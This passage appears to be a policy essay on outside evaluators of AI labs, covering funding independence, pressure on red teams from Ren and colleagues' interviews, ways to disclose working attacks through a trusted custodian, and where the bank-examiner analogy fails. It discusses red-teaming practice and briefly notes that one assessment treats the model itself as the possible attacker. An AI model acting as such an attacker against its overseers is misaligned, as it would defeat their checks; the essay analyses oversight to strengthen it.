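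Testers' right to publish still matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers would not have learned of this disagreement from a document that Anthropic alone controlled.

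Testers also differ in whether they take payment from developers. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and let it use their models for free. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all outside assessors payment that never depended on the results, and some declined it.

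Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic has written that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. With a shared fund, an evaluator's income would depend less on satisfying any one developer.

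None of these arrangements requires a common method. Both companies say standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and list the access it requested and OpenAI's decisions. These disclosures help readers judge how freely Transluce worked, but they don't require other evaluators to run the same tests. METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI examine such different subjects that even perfect reports from both would not show whose models are safer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access.

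### How the tested organization shapes the exercise

Testers may also feel pressure that isn't written into their contracts. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. The interviewees' employers included technology companies, outsourcing firms and universities.

One outsourced tester recalled that, on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another attacked a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. Managers at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for publicity, but later became angry and ordered the team to stop. Hiring an outside company didn't remove the pressure in either case. The success rate from a test like this depends partly on how much bad news the managers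 will accept.

Late testing makes such pressure more likely. Eleven participants said red teaming began after the software was built, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, a serious finding can delay the product and force expensive changes. Red teams also tended to be smaller than the teams defending the system. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

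Outside rules can also distort a test. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. A second team could reproduce this test fairly easily, but the test would miss any harmful answer that avoided the listed words. An engineer at another company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. A regulator that wants comparable results therefore has to avoid tests that are easy to repeat but that companies can easily pass without making their systems safer.

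Managers also influenced the attacks. One told testers to use their imagination and avoid methods already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed the weaknesses those methods exploit. This may help testers find new flaws, but the team would not learn whether the old ones were fixed.

Ren and colleagues relied on what people told them, and their seventeen interviews, partly arranged through participants' own contacts, can't show how common these problems are. The incentives are unlikely to be unique to China, since Knowles and colleagues heard similar accounts in Britain. An overseer could counter some of this pressure by fixing the scope and the stopping rule before the test, and by giving testers a contact outside the company to tell if a manager tries to change either. Transluce partly has such a contact, because it can take disputes to the safety committee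 of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the organization that controls the company.

### Letting others check an attack without helping them use it

If a red team publishes a working attack, other researchers can reproduce it, check how the judge scored it and try it on other models, but criminals can also use it. The developer can fix a hosted model, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the vulnerable version. The attack may also work on other companies' models, whose developers might learn of it only when it is published.

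Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. A delay may be enough for details of an attack, because publishing them is usually less dangerous once developers have blocked it. But information about how a company trains its models can stay valuable for much longer, and the company has an incentive to describe embarrassing facts as commercially sensitive. An outside party who can see the material should therefore decide whether such a claim is justified.

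Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay needs a fixed end date so that a slow repair doesn't postpone publication indefinitely. It also suits a single flaw better than a large set of test prompts, which developers could then train on.

A sealed test set, which a second team can run but not copy, protects only the prompts. A trusted custodian could protect the rest of the record too. Suppose a laboratory finds that an attack gets a model to help with nerve agents on 40 of 100 requests. The laboratory gives the custodian the prompts, transcripts and settings. The custodian has a second team repeat the attack on the same version of the model, and it works on 37 of the 100. The custodian then publishes both figures, the judge's error rates and the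 effort the attack took, but not the attack itself. Readers still have to trust the custodian, but they no longer have to rely only on the laboratory that found the attack or the company that owns the model.

A custodian of working attacks would be an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but considered both near-misses. A custodian would need strong security, and could reduce the damage from a theft by storing the most dangerous material offline or dividing it between institutions.

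A summary that pools findings from several developers reveals less about each one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to several developers' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and published a single report covering them all. The developers approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. This is the nearest AI equivalent to the annual findings that UK regulators publish about banks. But the developers joined voluntarily and controlled the release of their own information, so the published report may leave out the worst of what METR saw.

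### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is accurate about where METR's staff work and roughly what they can see, but misleading about their power. A bank can't remove its examiners, and its regulator can order it to fix a serious problem. METR can only publish its view, and Anthropic can end its access. METR can, however, criticize Anthropic in public, while US law generally keeps bank examiners' findings confidential.

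There are also far fewer leading AI developers than banks. UK regulators can describe a common weakness without exposing the firms that had it, but if a report on four AI developers mentioned that one had failed to monitor its internal agents, journalists and competitors would probably soon work out which one. Summaries may therefore have to name companies or leave out details that others could learn from. Naming companies would be better for buyers, but developers would be less likely to take part unless the law required it.

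AI models also change faster than banks' computer systems. Anthropic published safety reports on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 two months apart, so a test that ran as long as a bank's, which can take more than a year, would finish long after customers had moved to another model. Overseers could run a short, fixed test on every release and examine the developer's safeguards and procedures less often, since those may outlast any one model. METR already evaluates developers rather than individual models in its cross-company assessment, which it designed to be repeated periodically.

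The hardest part of bank testing to copy may be the choice of attackers. Investigators have studied past break-ins by the criminal gangs and hostile states that target banks, so testers have real methods to imitate. There is much less evidence about how someone would use a chatbot to build a biological weapon. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI deals with a threat that has no close equivalent in banking, because the possible attacker is the model itself. If each developer chooses its own threats, an authority can check that all of them ran a test but can't compare the results. To compare them, it would have to set a few threat models that every developer must test against, and revise those models as evidence of real misuse accumulates.
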